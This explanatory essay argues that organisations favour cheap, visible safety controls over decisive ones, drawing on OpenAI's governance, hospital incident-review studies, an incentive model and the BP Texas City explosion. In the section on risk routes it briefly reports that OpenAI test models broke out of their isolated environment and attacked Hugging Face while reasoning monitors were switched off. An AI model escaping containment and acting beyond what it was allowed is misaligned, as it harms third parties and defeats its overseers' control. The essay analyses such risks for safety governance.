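# Why safety effort flows toward easy controls and away from the decisive ones

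## Easy and decisive safety controls

A safety control is any measure meant to make harm less likely or less severe, such as a guard on a saw, a filter on a chatbot's answers, a rule that two people must sign for a shipment of poison, or a law. Chemical plants, hospitals and AI companies all choose among many such controls. A common complaint is that they adopt the cheap and visible ones early, but postpone or never adopt those that cost money, cause delays or take decisions out of managers' hands.

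OpenAI has controls of both kinds. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety practices correspond to new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Such a document takes some staff time to write, anyone can read it, and it leaves executives about as free to launch products as before.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, with authority to halt the release of any new system it finds unsafe. The committee needs no laboratory and very little money, but it can overrule the company's executives on a launch. It has used this power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, Kolter testified in court that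 the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for more data had held up other models.

The power's usefulness depends on who holds it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff, and Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Delaware's attorney general required a second such director within a year, as Delaware News reported in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed the researcher Paul Christiano, who will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

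OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A deployer, such as a bank with a chatbot, uses such a model or sells a service that runs on it, and usually did not make the model. Many frontier developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks are mostly built around promises of the form "if a model can do this, then we will add that safeguard".

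### The hierarchy of controls

The best-known ranking of controls by strength is CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, which sets out five levels for workplace hazards, from strongest to weakest. In a workshop where staff breathe fumes from a cancer-causing solvent, elimination means redesigning the work so that nobody needs the solvent. Substitution means using something less harmful, as printers do when they replace solvent-based inks with plant-based ones. Engineering controls keep the solvent but put a barrier between it and the worker, such as a sealed process or an extractor hood. Administrative controls change what people do, for example by rotating jobs so that each worker spends fewer hours near the fumes. Personal protective equipment, here a respirator, is the weakest level.

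The order reflects how much each level depends on people's continued effort. A sealed process still works when everyone is tired, but a respirator works only if it fits, somebody maintains it and the worker wears it every time. Hospitals use a similar ranking for the changes they make after a patient is harmed.

Higher-ranked controls do not always cost more. According to CDC, engineering controls tend to cost more than rules or protective equipment at first but less over time, and elimination may be the cheapest option while a process is still being designed. Once the process is running, elimination is among the hardest controls to implement, so waiting can make it expensive.

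Workplaces rarely use the controls at the top of the ranking. In *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact*, Ajslev, Møller and colleagues (2022) followed 12 well-regarded safety coordinators on Danish construction projects for 107 working days. The coordinators got 280 measures adopted. About 54% were administrative, with safety meetings the largest group, and 35% were engineering controls such as railings and clearer walkways. Eight measures were substitutions and two were eliminations, the top two levels. Protective equipment, the weakest level, made up only 7.5%, so the coordinators were not simply defaulting to the weakest controls.

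Rikhotso, Morodi and Masekameni (2023), in *Noise risk assessments within the adequately controlled and reasonably practicable philosophies*, examined the noise records of 21 South African plants owned by four companies with confirmed cases of hearing loss. Administrative controls appeared in the records of 18 plants and hearing protectors in 16, but engineering controls appeared in only five and elimination in one. Two of the records were too unclear to classify. The assessments also left out any cost-benefit analysis, and nothing in the records suggests that anyone had priced quieter machinery, let alone found it too expensive. The four companies were a convenience sample, so they cannot represent an industry.

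The ranking is harder to apply to AI. For products in general, the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 reduces it to three steps: safe design, then guards, then information for the user. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) tried to order AI mitigations in a similar way in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, starting with training data. Filtering dangerous material out of that data resembles safe design, because users can't extract what the model never learned. But the evidence so far suggests that filtering can keep out complex scientific knowledge and can't reliably keep out simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Methods that make a trained model "unlearn" a skill work in most situations but fail when a determined user attacks them. AI developers have to assess how each control affects the risk, whereas a factory manager can roughly judge a control's strength from its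 place in the hierarchy.

### What makes a control easy

An easy control is cheap, quick to introduce, and visible to outsiders, and it leaves managers free to decide as before. These four properties can vary independently.

How easy a control is to adopt depends most obviously on the money and engineering effort it takes. Delay matters too, since a month of outside testing may cost little in fees but put a company far behind its competitors. Visibility makes a control more attractive because customers, journalists and regulators give credit for what they can see, so a published policy earns credit that a well-designed lock on a server does not.

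Leaders lose discretion when they adopt a control that can overrule them or bind their later choices. This loss rarely appears in a budget, but it shows in how companies draft their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 25% for proof that its safeguards would be sufficient. The framework contained no such proof in advance and left the judgement to the "appropriate corporate governance body", which commits the company only to considering the question later.

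A control can cost little money and still take away much of a company's discretion. OpenAI's committee is the clearest example. Another is the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the company, which allows directors to consider only the company's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders, on safety and security issues. That clause cost nothing to adopt. Protecting a model from theft is nearly the opposite. It is expensive and slows researchers down, but it leaves management as free as before to decide what to release.

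### What makes a control decisive

A control is decisive if its absence limits how much all the others can reduce the risk. Simple arithmetic shows what this means.

Suppose a model can cause serious harm in two ways. Someone could misuse the public service, or someone could steal the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and run it without the developer's safeguards. If each route has a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a given year, an invented figure, the total risk is about 2% a year.

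Now the developer installs filters that stop 90% of the harm through the public service. That route's contribution falls to 0.1% and the total to 1.1%. Perfect filters would lower the total only to 1%, because a thief can run the model without them. Adding a second, independent filter that stops 90% of what gets through the first would cut the total by 0.09 percentage points. Security that prevented only half of the thefts would cut it by 0.5 points, more than five times as much.

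In general, if route *i* carries a risk *rᵢ* and the controls on it stop a share *eᵢ*, then for small risks the total is roughly

R = Σ rᵢ (1 − eᵢ)

If a route has no control, its *eᵢ* is zero, and the total cannot fall below that route's *rᵢ*, whatever the organisation does elsewhere. The missing control is more decisive when this floor is higher.

A control can therefore be both easy and decisive. Filters are fairly easy, and they are decisive in the example too, because without them even perfect protection of the weights still leaves 1%. Theft is the pressing problem only because the filters are already in place, so the most decisive next step depends on what an organisation has already done.

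The same arithmetic limits defence in depth, the practice of stacking independent layers so that one catches what another misses. Bengio and colleagues recommend layers across the technical system, the organisation and society, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers running from research to public release. But five layers on the public service give no protection against someone who steals the model.

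Real systems have more than two routes, and some of them are missing from the developer's list. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack involved neither public misuse of the service nor stolen weights, so even a correct calculation based on the two routes above would have underestimated the risk. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as Not For Private Gain recounts.

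### Ten AI controls compared

The table rates ten controls on the four parts of ease and on their likely effect on total risk. "Discretion" means how much freedom management loses.

| Control | Money and effort | Delay | Visible outside | Discretion lost | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Low | None | High | Low | Small: stops only users who obey it |
| Staff training | Low | Low | Low | Low | Small: relies on attention |
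| Model evaluations | Medium | Medium | High | Low, unless results bind | None directly; large if a bad result triggers action |
| Output filters | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Large for the public service, none for stolen weights |
| Monitoring | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium: catches what filters miss, where it is switched on |
| Weight security | High | Medium | Low | Low | Large: little else addresses theft |
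| External audit | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Medium: finds faults that others must fix |
| Independent veto | Low | None until used | Medium | High | Large, if the holder is well informed and willing |
| Pause | High | High | High | High | Large while it lasts |
| Not building the system | High, in lost income | Permanent | Low | High | Removes the developer's own risk entirely |

These placements are judgements, and a reader could move several of them. A veto over releases does nothing about a model that the company uses only internally, and the Hugging Face attack began with such a model. Weight security ranges from ordinary office precautions to defences against the most capable states. The research institute RAND divides this range into five levels, and the "high" cost rating is fair only for the upper ones. Not building a system reduces risk only a little if a competitor builds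 it the following month.

The ten rows are also a small selection of safety measures. The taxonomy that *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) starts from drew on 831 measures from 13 frameworks. Such taxonomies sort measures by type, which does not show which ones are easy and which are decisive. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), for example, lists the power to veto a deployment in the same governance subcategory as ethics boards and crisis simulation training, though a veto would probably constrain a chief executive far more than the other two.

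Expert opinion partly supports the table. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists to rate 27 measures against four kinds of large-scale risk. Depending on the risk, 62–87% agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective, and 51–84% said the same of filters on inputs and outputs. Advanced information security, which has a high rating in the table, drew a mixed response. This doesn't necessarily contradict the table, because the specialists rated each measure by how far it would reduce a given risk, and a measure that closes one neglected route may score low on that scale.

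The survey gives stronger evidence about feasibility. At least 91% of the specialists considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. If they are right, money, delay and discretion are more likely explanations for a missing control than lack of know-how. But only 7.9% of the respondents worked in industry, so the people best placed to know the practical obstacles were mostly absent. Uuk and colleagues also told participants to assume that each measure was legally required and well executed, so the responses don't reflect the difficulty of getting a measure adopted and carried out well, which is the problem at issue here.

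### The claim in a form that can fail

A testable version of "companies do the easy things first" is that, among controls of similar value, organisations first adopt those that are cheaper, more visible and less binding on management.

The claim needs the words "of similar value" because otherwise a company that sensibly installed good filters before an expensive, useless gadget would count as evidence for it. Even with those words, part of the claim describes ordinary good management, since a company should adopt the cheaper of two equally useful controls first. Visibility and discretion, however, don't make a control better at preventing harm, so if they speed or slow adoption after allowing for cost and value, something other than safety is influencing which controls companies adopt first.

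To test this claim, an investigator must rate the value and ease of each control without considering who adopted it. Otherwise the investigator could call every popular control easy, which would make the claim true by definition. One usable pair comes from the survey by Uuk and colleagues, in which specialists gave broadly similar ratings to input and output filters and to externally set risk thresholds that force an immediate halt (51–78% agreement). Only the thresholds take authority away from management, so if the claim is right, developers will have adopted the filters well before they accept the thresholds.

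The Danish coordinators succeeded with 280 proposals and were refused on 71. The refused measures were a similar mix to the successful ones. About half were administrative and 37% were engineering controls. Site managers refused roughly one in five proposals at each of those two levels, which by itself suggests no particular resistance to the stronger controls. But only 15 of the 351 proposals were eliminations or substitutions. Ajslev and colleagues think experienced coordinators probably know how much room they have and seldom suggest anything outside usual practice. If so, much of the selection happens before a measure is proposed, and a study that compares only acceptances with refusals will miss it.

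It would count against the claim if organisations left cheap, visible, undemanding controls unadopted for years, or if they regularly accepted binding controls as early as non-binding ones of the same cost and value. The claim would also be unnecessary if organisations adopted controls in order of how much risk they removed, and knowing how easy each control was did not improve the prediction.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its new GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Holding back a flagship product is about as expensive as a control gets, so the decision is evidence against the part of the claim about cost, though a single case settles little. The case may also support the rest of the claim, because OpenAI presented the decision as its own and so kept the right to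 decide.

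## What hospitals change after a patient is harmed

Hospitals are a good place to test whether organisations prefer easy controls, because after a serious incident they record what went wrong and what they plan to change. Researchers who had no part in those decisions can then rate the changes.

### Root cause analysis

Most of these records come from root cause analysis, in which a small team works back from a harmful event or near miss to the conditions that allowed it. Hospitals do this in different ways. The National Patient Safety Foundation's guide *RCA2* (2015), written by a panel of mostly American safety specialists, describes how they think it should be done.

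Staff first look after the patient, make the area safe and set aside any equipment involved. Within 72 hours, someone scores the event by how bad the harm could plausibly have been and how likely it is to happen again. If the score is high enough, the hospital appoints a team of four to six people. Anyone involved in the event is kept off the team because guilt or self-protection could skew their judgement. The team interviews them, and usually the patient and family too. It also visits the scene, draws a diagram of what happened in order, compares this with what should have happened and asks why each difference arose.

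The team turns the answers into a list of contributing causes, worded to describe conditions without blaming individuals, and then proposes actions to address them. One person with enough authority is responsible for carrying out each action, and somebody later measures whether it worked. The panel considers the choice of actions the most important step in RCA2, which stands for "root cause analysis and action".

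### Strong, medium and weak actions

To help teams choose, the guide recommends a ranking that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a nationwide hospital system, developed in 2001. The VA modelled it on the workplace hierarchy of controls, which also ranks actions higher the less they rely on people's effort. The VA's version has only three levels, which researchers usually call strong, medium and weak.

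Suppose nurses keep entering the wrong rate on an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein, because the keypad is confusing. The *Event Investigation and Analysis Guide* from AHRQ, a US government health agency, rates fixes by strength, using a list adapted from the VA. Replacing the pump with a model that nurses tried before the purchase is a strong action. Putting a checklist beside the pump is a medium action, because it helps only those who use it. Training nurses on the confusing pump is a weak action. The *Action Hierarchy Tool* from CMPA, a Canadian association for doctors, gives nearly the same example of a weak action: "Demonstrate correct usage of hard-to-use medical equipment."

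Visible involvement by leaders counts as a strong action even though it changes no equipment. In several studies, a new policy counts as weak but a revision of an existing one counts as medium, which greatly affects some of the results below.

### What the studies found

In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) read all 214 root cause analyses of serious incidents over two years in Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes. Two of them rated each recommendation separately, and the third settled disagreements. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 300 investigations into the most serious incidents in three Australian states.

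*Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) is the widest survey, a review of 11 studies covering 171 hospitals. The Hong Kong study is one of the 11 and supplies about a sixth of the recommendations, so the two results are not independent.

In *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports*, Valkonen, Haatainen and colleagues (2024) rated 5,463 medication error reports that staff at a Finnish university hospital had filed voluntarily. They gave each report the rating of its strongest action.

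| Study | What the researchers rated | Strong | Medium | Weak | No action, or impossible to rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues | 760 recommendations | 2% | 15% | 82% | None |
| Lea and colleagues | 4,579 recommendations | 5% | 20% | 46% | 29% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,006 recommendations, some with several ratings | 6% | 51% | 43% | Under 1% |
| Valkonen and colleagues | Documented actions in 5,463 reports | 2% | 9% | 47% | 42% |

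The share of strong actions is low everywhere. Leaving out the recommendations that Lea and colleagues could not rank raises their figure to only 6.8%. One of the few strong recommendations in the Australian sample was to change an electronic form so that only a doctor of a certain seniority could alter the criteria for an emergency call.

The boundary between medium and weak recommendations is much less stable. The most common recommendation in Australia was to review or improve an existing policy, which counts as medium. In Hong Kong it was training, which counts as weak and made up 61% of recommendations. Which recommendations go unrated also depends partly on wording. Lea and colleagues classed 280 recommendations to "provide counseling" from one Brazilian hospital as vague, whereas Kwok and colleagues counted counselling as weak.

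### From cause to recommendation

One Hong Kong report concerned a wrong dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing. The investigators named unclear spoken communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist as one root cause. They did not explain what had been unclear, for instance whether someone misheard a number or left out a unit. They recommended sharing the incident at a training forum and the nurses' meeting.

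Staff at that meeting would learn that a dose had gone wrong, but the next spoken order would pass between the same three roles in the same way. Kwok and colleagues think the team should have found out how and why the communication broke down and then improved that exchange. One possibility is to require whoever receives a spoken drug order to repeat it back, which CMPA lists as a medium action. Kwok and colleagues also point out that hospitals routinely share incidents with staff, so the recommendation added almost nothing.

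The gentamicin team apparently never considered a better fix, but some teams did in another group of Hong Kong incidents, in which patients received drugs they were known to be allergic to. Staff had typed the allergies into a free-text box, which the medication software could not check against new prescriptions. Some reports recommended converting the free text into structured entries that the software could check. Other reports on the same fault recommended training or stricter compliance with the rule to check a patient's allergy history.

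A department can arrange training by itself, but changing the software is much harder because all of Hong Kong's public hospitals share one clinical record system. A proposed change has to go through consultations, several committees and technical tests, which usually takes months if not years.

Ajslev and colleagues suspected that Danish safety coordinators dropped their more ambitious ideas before proposing them. The Finnish reports show what happens to the ideas that people do propose, because each report has separate spaces for the reporter's proposal, the manager's proposal and the action taken. Reporters made a strong proposal in 253 cases, and only 25 (9.9%) ended in a strong action. Another 35 ended in a medium action and 98 in a weak one. In the remaining 95, the hospital documented no action or described one too vaguely to rate.

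Hospitals rarely acted on proposals that needed money. Reporters asked for more staff in 124 reports, but only 16 reports documented an increase. Discussion or counselling was the documented action in 1,486 reports, though reporters had suggested it in only five.

More than half of the reporters' own proposals were weak, and many just told colleagues to be more careful, so managers were not simply turning down good ideas. Of the 106 strong actions the hospital documented, 81 followed a weaker or vague proposal, or no proposal at all. Valkonen and colleagues add that some strong proposals may have been beyond the hospital's means, and that managers may have made changes without recording them.

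### Why investigators settle for weak actions

The people who run these reviews often blame their own lack of authority. In *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 110 people with experience of the process, singly or in groups; 99 of them were in Australia. They described a "learned powerlessness" in which investigators could see a problem and its solution but left the solution out of the report, because they expected executives to reject anything that needed money or system-wide changes.

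When investigators did include such a recommendation, executives sometimes weakened it before signing the report. Participants said this happened most with proposals that needed resources or might seem to criticize the health service. The National Patient Safety Foundation wants leaders to review recommendations to make sure they are strong enough.

A strong recommendation also somewhat reduces executives' discretion, because once they accept it, it may go into a tracking system with a completion date. But this account comes largely from investigators. Only five of the 79 participants who stated their position were executives, and 58% of those surveyed agreed that their organisations accept and support recommendations.

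Deadlines are another common complaint. Queensland allows 90 days for a review of the most serious incidents. A participant from New South Wales said reviewers there had to rush their recommendations at the end of the 60-day limit, and wanted another month just to write them. The limits themselves may not be too short, since the National Patient Safety Foundation cites advice to finish within 30 to 45 days. The larger problem may be that reviewers have too much other work. The Foundation says hospitals should give them time for reviews during normal shifts, but Bierbaum and colleagues repeatedly heard about high workloads and burnout.

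Many investigators also lack training. Hong Kong's Hospital Authority last ran central courses in root cause analysis in 2009, so most panel members in the period Kwok and colleagues studied had no formal preparation. In the survey by Bierbaum and colleagues, only half of respondents agreed that investigators have the right knowledge and skills.

But better preparation does not seem to be enough. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) studied clinical teams in four British hospitals. The teams had training in hazard analysis and protected time for it, and they were looking for hazards in advance, so they were not under pressure to explain a particular accident. Of the 42 controls they planned, 35 were still administrative, the second-lowest level of the workplace hierarchy. The result would look somewhat better on the VA's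 ranking, under which a standardised procedure can count as strong.

Bowditch and colleagues partly blame the methods of investigation. Investigators rely mainly on interviews and documents, which readily show what a nurse or doctor did. They seldom watch ordinary work on the ward, which might reveal why most people do it that way. In almost every report in the Australian sample, investigators said they took a systems approach. Even so, 47% of the contributing factors they found concerned the people involved, and in 32 of the 300 investigations they found no other kind.

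The investigation method may not be the main reason hospitals choose weak actions. England's National Health Service has replaced root cause analysis with an approach that examines how staff, tasks, equipment and organisation interact. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it at one mental health trust. The newer reports involved families more and scored higher for systems thinking, but 89% of their recommendations were administrative, compared with 82% before.

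Fourteen reports are too few to show that the new method made matters worse, and the later ones covered only deaths and homicides, while the earlier ones covered a wider range of incidents. But the reports show no sign of a move towards stronger controls. The Hong Kong figures also suggest that finding the right cause is not enough. About half of the root causes concerned the system, such as equipment, communication or training, yet 82% of the recommendations were weak, so investigators must often have answered a system problem with a weak action.

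Cost and lack of authority therefore seem to explain more than poor training or poor methods do. None of these studies tested this directly, for example by giving some investigators a budget and comparing their recommendations with the others'.

### Does the ranking predict results?

Actions ranked as strong may not prevent more harm than those ranked as weak. The ranking sorts actions by type, not by measured results, and Liberati and colleagues doubt that it can predict which actions will succeed in a hospital.

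They argue that a category such as "training" covers very different things, such as a lecture and a realistic team simulation, which may have quite different effects. Some successful safety programmes have relied heavily on training. The 35 administrative controls in their own study were just as varied. Only three were training, and the others included a trolley that kept equipment for treating sepsis in one place, more senior nursing support on the ward and structured handovers between staff.

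The ranking also leaves out how well an action fits the hazard and whether people support it. If staff don't know how to carry out a procedure, teaching them may do more good than buying new equipment. Any control can fail if influential clinicians ignore it or managers don't back it.

Supporters of the ranking accept part of this. The National Patient Safety Foundation says that training and policy changes are often necessary but unlikely to be enough alone. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, also calls weaker actions often necessary in its *guidelines for development of strong corrective actions*. A hospital that buys a better pump still has to teach people to use it. If it also updates the policy and tells other wards, one strong action will appear in the records beside several weaker ones.

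The share of recommendations that are strong can therefore make hospitals look worse than they are. A fairer measure is the share of investigations that produced at least one strong action. In the Australian sample, about 20% did, while 10% proposed only weak actions. That is better than the 6% figure suggests, but most investigations still produced no strong action.

There is very little evidence on outcomes. Lea and colleagues found that none of the 11 studies they reviewed gave full figures on whether similar incidents happened again, and that hospitals use rankings of safety controls with little empirical support. In one of the studies, from intensive care units, local managers judged that 84% of the actions taken had made things better or much better, but they were assessing their own hospitals' work. Counting later incidents is also unreliable, because reporting systems catch only a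 minority of them and a rise in reports may just mean that staff have become more willing to report.

Hong Kong's Hospital Authority checks every six months whether hospitals are carrying out the recommendations, but it does not evaluate the results. In the survey by Bierbaum and colleagues, 36% of people who work on reviews agreed that recommendations lead to real improvements in safety, and 40% neither agreed nor disagreed. Hospitals still use the workplace hierarchy to judge controls. According to *Fall prevention through a systems approach*, 483 patient safety specialists in England completed a national course that encouraged them to do so.

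Hospitals clearly favour actions that rely on staff behaviour, but nobody knows how much harm this causes. That uncertainty limits what the figures can show about easy controls in general, since a preference for easier actions is a problem only if the harder ones would have done more good.

Individual cases are easier to judge because one can ask what each action would change. Liberati and colleagues propose matching the control to the hazard. By that test, the software fix is better in the allergy cases, because the software could not warn anyone about an allergy it could not read. Training would leave that fault in place and depend on staff noticing the entry every time. The gentamicin recommendation fails the same test because the investigators never established what had been unclear, so they had nothing specific to teach.

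## Why effort follows what can be measured

Within weeks of an incident, a hospital can count how many nurses it has retrained, but it may never find out whether the retraining prevented another incident. Most safety work can be counted in this way, but its effect is hard to measure because an accident that didn't happen leaves no record. If managers reward what they can count, staff have a reason to favour countable controls even when a better one costs no more.

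Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gave economists their standard account of this problem. It uses teachers' pay as an illustration. Test scores measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so opponents of test-based pay argued that teachers would neglect what the tests don't measure and that a fixed salary would work better. Holmstrom and Milgrom found conditions under which the opponents are right.

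### A model with two tasks

In the model, a principal (such as an employer) wants several things done, and an agent (such as an employee) does them. The principal can't observe effort, so pay depends on measured results, which reflect both effort and luck. If there were only one task, the principal would just have to decide how strongly to reward it, but with several, the rewards also affect how the agent divides attention among them.

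Holmstrom and Milgrom allow almost any cost of effort, but a simple formula makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose a safety manager divides effort between visible work, such as publishing policies, and decisive work, such as preventing theft. Call the effort on visible work t₁ and the effort on decisive work t₂. The manager earns a₁ for each unit of visible work and a₂ for each unit of decisive work, in money, promotion or praise. The effort costs the manager

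C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + k·t₁·t₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of work on a task more tiring than the last. The number k, here between 0 and 1, measures how much the tasks compete. If k is 0, work on one task doesn't make the other harder, while if k is close to 1, both draw on almost the same hours and energy.

The manager chooses the efforts that make a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C as large as possible. That means working on each task until the reward for one more unit equals its cost:

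a₁ = t₁ + k·t₂

a₂ = t₂ + k·t₁

Solving these two equations gives

t₁ = (a₁ − k·a₂) / (1 − k²)

t₂ = (a₂ − k·a₁) / (1 − k²)

Each task's reward has a minus sign in the other task's formula. A bigger reward for visible work therefore reduces decisive work, even if the reward for decisive work stays the same. (The formulas hold as long as neither effort comes out negative.)

Suppose k is 0.5, visible work earns 1 per unit and decisive work earns 0.5. Then t₁ = (1 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1 and t₂ = (0.5 − 0.5)/0.75 = 0, so the manager does no decisive work even though it is rewarded. The table compares this with two other sets of rewards, assuming a unit of decisive work is worth four times as much to the organisation as a unit of visible work.

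| Rewards | a₁ | a₂ | Visible effort | Decisive effort | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower reward for visible work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 |
| Higher reward for decisive work | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3.33 |

Halving the reward for visible work makes the manager work less in total, but the organisation gains because some of the remaining effort goes to the more valuable task.

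A cut in a₁ helps only if k times the relative value of decisive work is more than 1, so in this example decisive work must be worth more than twice as much as visible work. If it were worth only 1.5 times as much, the same cut would lower the total benefit from 1 to about 0.83.

The result also depends on the tasks competing with each other. If visible work makes decisive work easier, k is negative and a reward for either task encourages both. With k at −0.5, the starting rewards would produce about 1.67 units of visible work and 1.33 of decisive work. Applying the model to a refinery or an AI company therefore requires first checking whether the two kinds of work get in each other's way.

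### Why the reward for decisive work stays low

The table suggests an obvious remedy, which is to pay more for decisive work. The difficulty is measuring it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that agents dislike risk, so an agent whose pay depends heavily on luck will want compensation for the gamble. When the tasks don't compete, the best reward for each one is

a = B / (1 + r·c·σ²)

Here B is what an extra unit of work is worth to the principal, r is how much the agent dislikes risk, and c is how quickly the work becomes more tiring (1 in the example above). σ² is the variance of the random error in the results.

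Suppose r is 1. Visible work is worth 1 and the principal can measure it exactly, so its reward is 1. Decisive work is worth 4, but its error variance is 7, so its reward is 4/8, or 0.5. These are the starting rewards in the table. If the principal set each reward sensibly on its own but forgot that the tasks compete for the same hours, the manager would do no decisive work.

Rare accidents are especially hard to measure. Suppose good management halves a plant's yearly chance of a major explosion from 1% to 0.5%. The badly run plant has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an explosion, and the well-run plant about 95%, so the owner learns very little from a decade without one. But if a training course halves minor injuries from 40 a year to 20, the owner can see the difference within a year. Delay makes the problem worse, because a manager who neglects maintenance may have changed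 jobs before anything breaks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the problem can arise even if agents don't mind risk, when the principal can't observe the benefits well enough. That makes the model easier to apply to whole companies.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest some remedies besides better measurement. The principal can pay a fixed wage, which works if people will put in reasonable effort without a bonus. The principal can also restrict competing activities, or put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a strong bonus for the first job doesn't draw effort away from the second.

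Some evidence from business fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which were more likely to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. They also note that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus based on sales or profit. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they are weaker evidence than a test designed in advance.

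### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any. The level gauge showed the liquid falling when it was rising, and a separate alarm failed to go off. The tower overflowed into a vent system from the 1950s, which had no flare to burn off escaping fuel. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers and injuring another 180 people. BP had placed some of the trailers as close as 37 metres from the vent system.

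Two investigations published reports in 2007, one by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, and the other by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). BP set up the panel at the Board's urging, and it is known as the Baker Panel after former secretary of state James Baker.

Both reports distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are rarer but can kill many people at once. A refinery can reduce falls with handrails and training while its pipes corrode. Good performance on one kind of safety is weak evidence of good performance on the other, because explosions are too rare to affect injury rates in a normal year.

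BP's safety incentives mostly rewarded personal safety. In the refinery's bonus scheme, cost counted for 50% and safety for 10%, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. In 2003–2004 the scheme's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which excluded deaths. Managers' individual contracts also covered deaths and vehicle accidents, but not process safety. In 2004 a new programme produced 48,000 observations of how people worked, but it typically didn't examine safety systems or process hazards.

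In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting senior executive that the recordable injury rate was the "best ever". But the Baker Panel found that the refinery's reported leaks and other losses of containment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. The number of overdue equipment inspections fell over the same period, from 2,105 to 1,788, although the refinery didn't count the same types of equipment each year.

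A change to bonuses at the refinery comes close to a test of the model. Until 2003, bonuses depended partly on the share of process safety tasks from audits and investigations that staff completed on time. BP then dropped this measure. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in bonuses. The refinery was also short of money and kept changing its leaders, so the bonus change may not explain the whole drop.

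BP could measure some of its process safety work. The company's central safety staff told a board committee in 2003 that they would monitor leaks and overdue inspections, but their report the following year left both out. After three serious incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, BP had also acknowledged that injury rates could "provide a false sense of security". The low reward for process safety was therefore partly BP's choice, not only a result of measurement error.

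Managers had other reasons to put off expensive work. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees shortly before the explosion found that personal safety got more attention because it counted for or against managers during their current posting. The consequences of poor maintenance might come later, "on someone else's watch". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophic accidents.

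The refinery's strategy also favoured controls near the bottom of the workplace hierarchy. In July 2004 its leaders told the same visiting executive that they were choosing "more people-dependent and operational controls" over new hardware where possible. They said this would save capital but leave less room for human error. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, budget pressure also affected several decisions not to replace the vent system.

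The two investigations differ somewhat on money. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that years of cost-cutting had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. The Baker Panel said it lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety work for budget reasons. If the Board is right, better measurement alone would probably not have been enough, since safety would still have determined only a tenth of the bonus, even if measured perfectly.

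BP's executives considered intervening further at Texas City, but a senior safety manager told investigators that they held back because injury rates had improved. The main federal workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

After the explosion, BP began tracking uncontrolled releases and overdue inspections across the company. These measures are better, but they can also mislead. One BP refinery counted each overdue measuring point on a pipe, while another counted a whole piping system as one item. Staff can also satisfy a measure without doing the work it is meant to track. At Texas City, they had ticked off important steps in the start-up procedure without completing them.

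### What AI companies can count

Executives at an AI company reward their staff, and outsiders such as customers and regulators reward the company. Neither group can see a theft of model weights that good security prevented, or a loss of control that never happened, so both rely largely on published policies and test scores. Rankings of companies' safety practices are also based largely on these.

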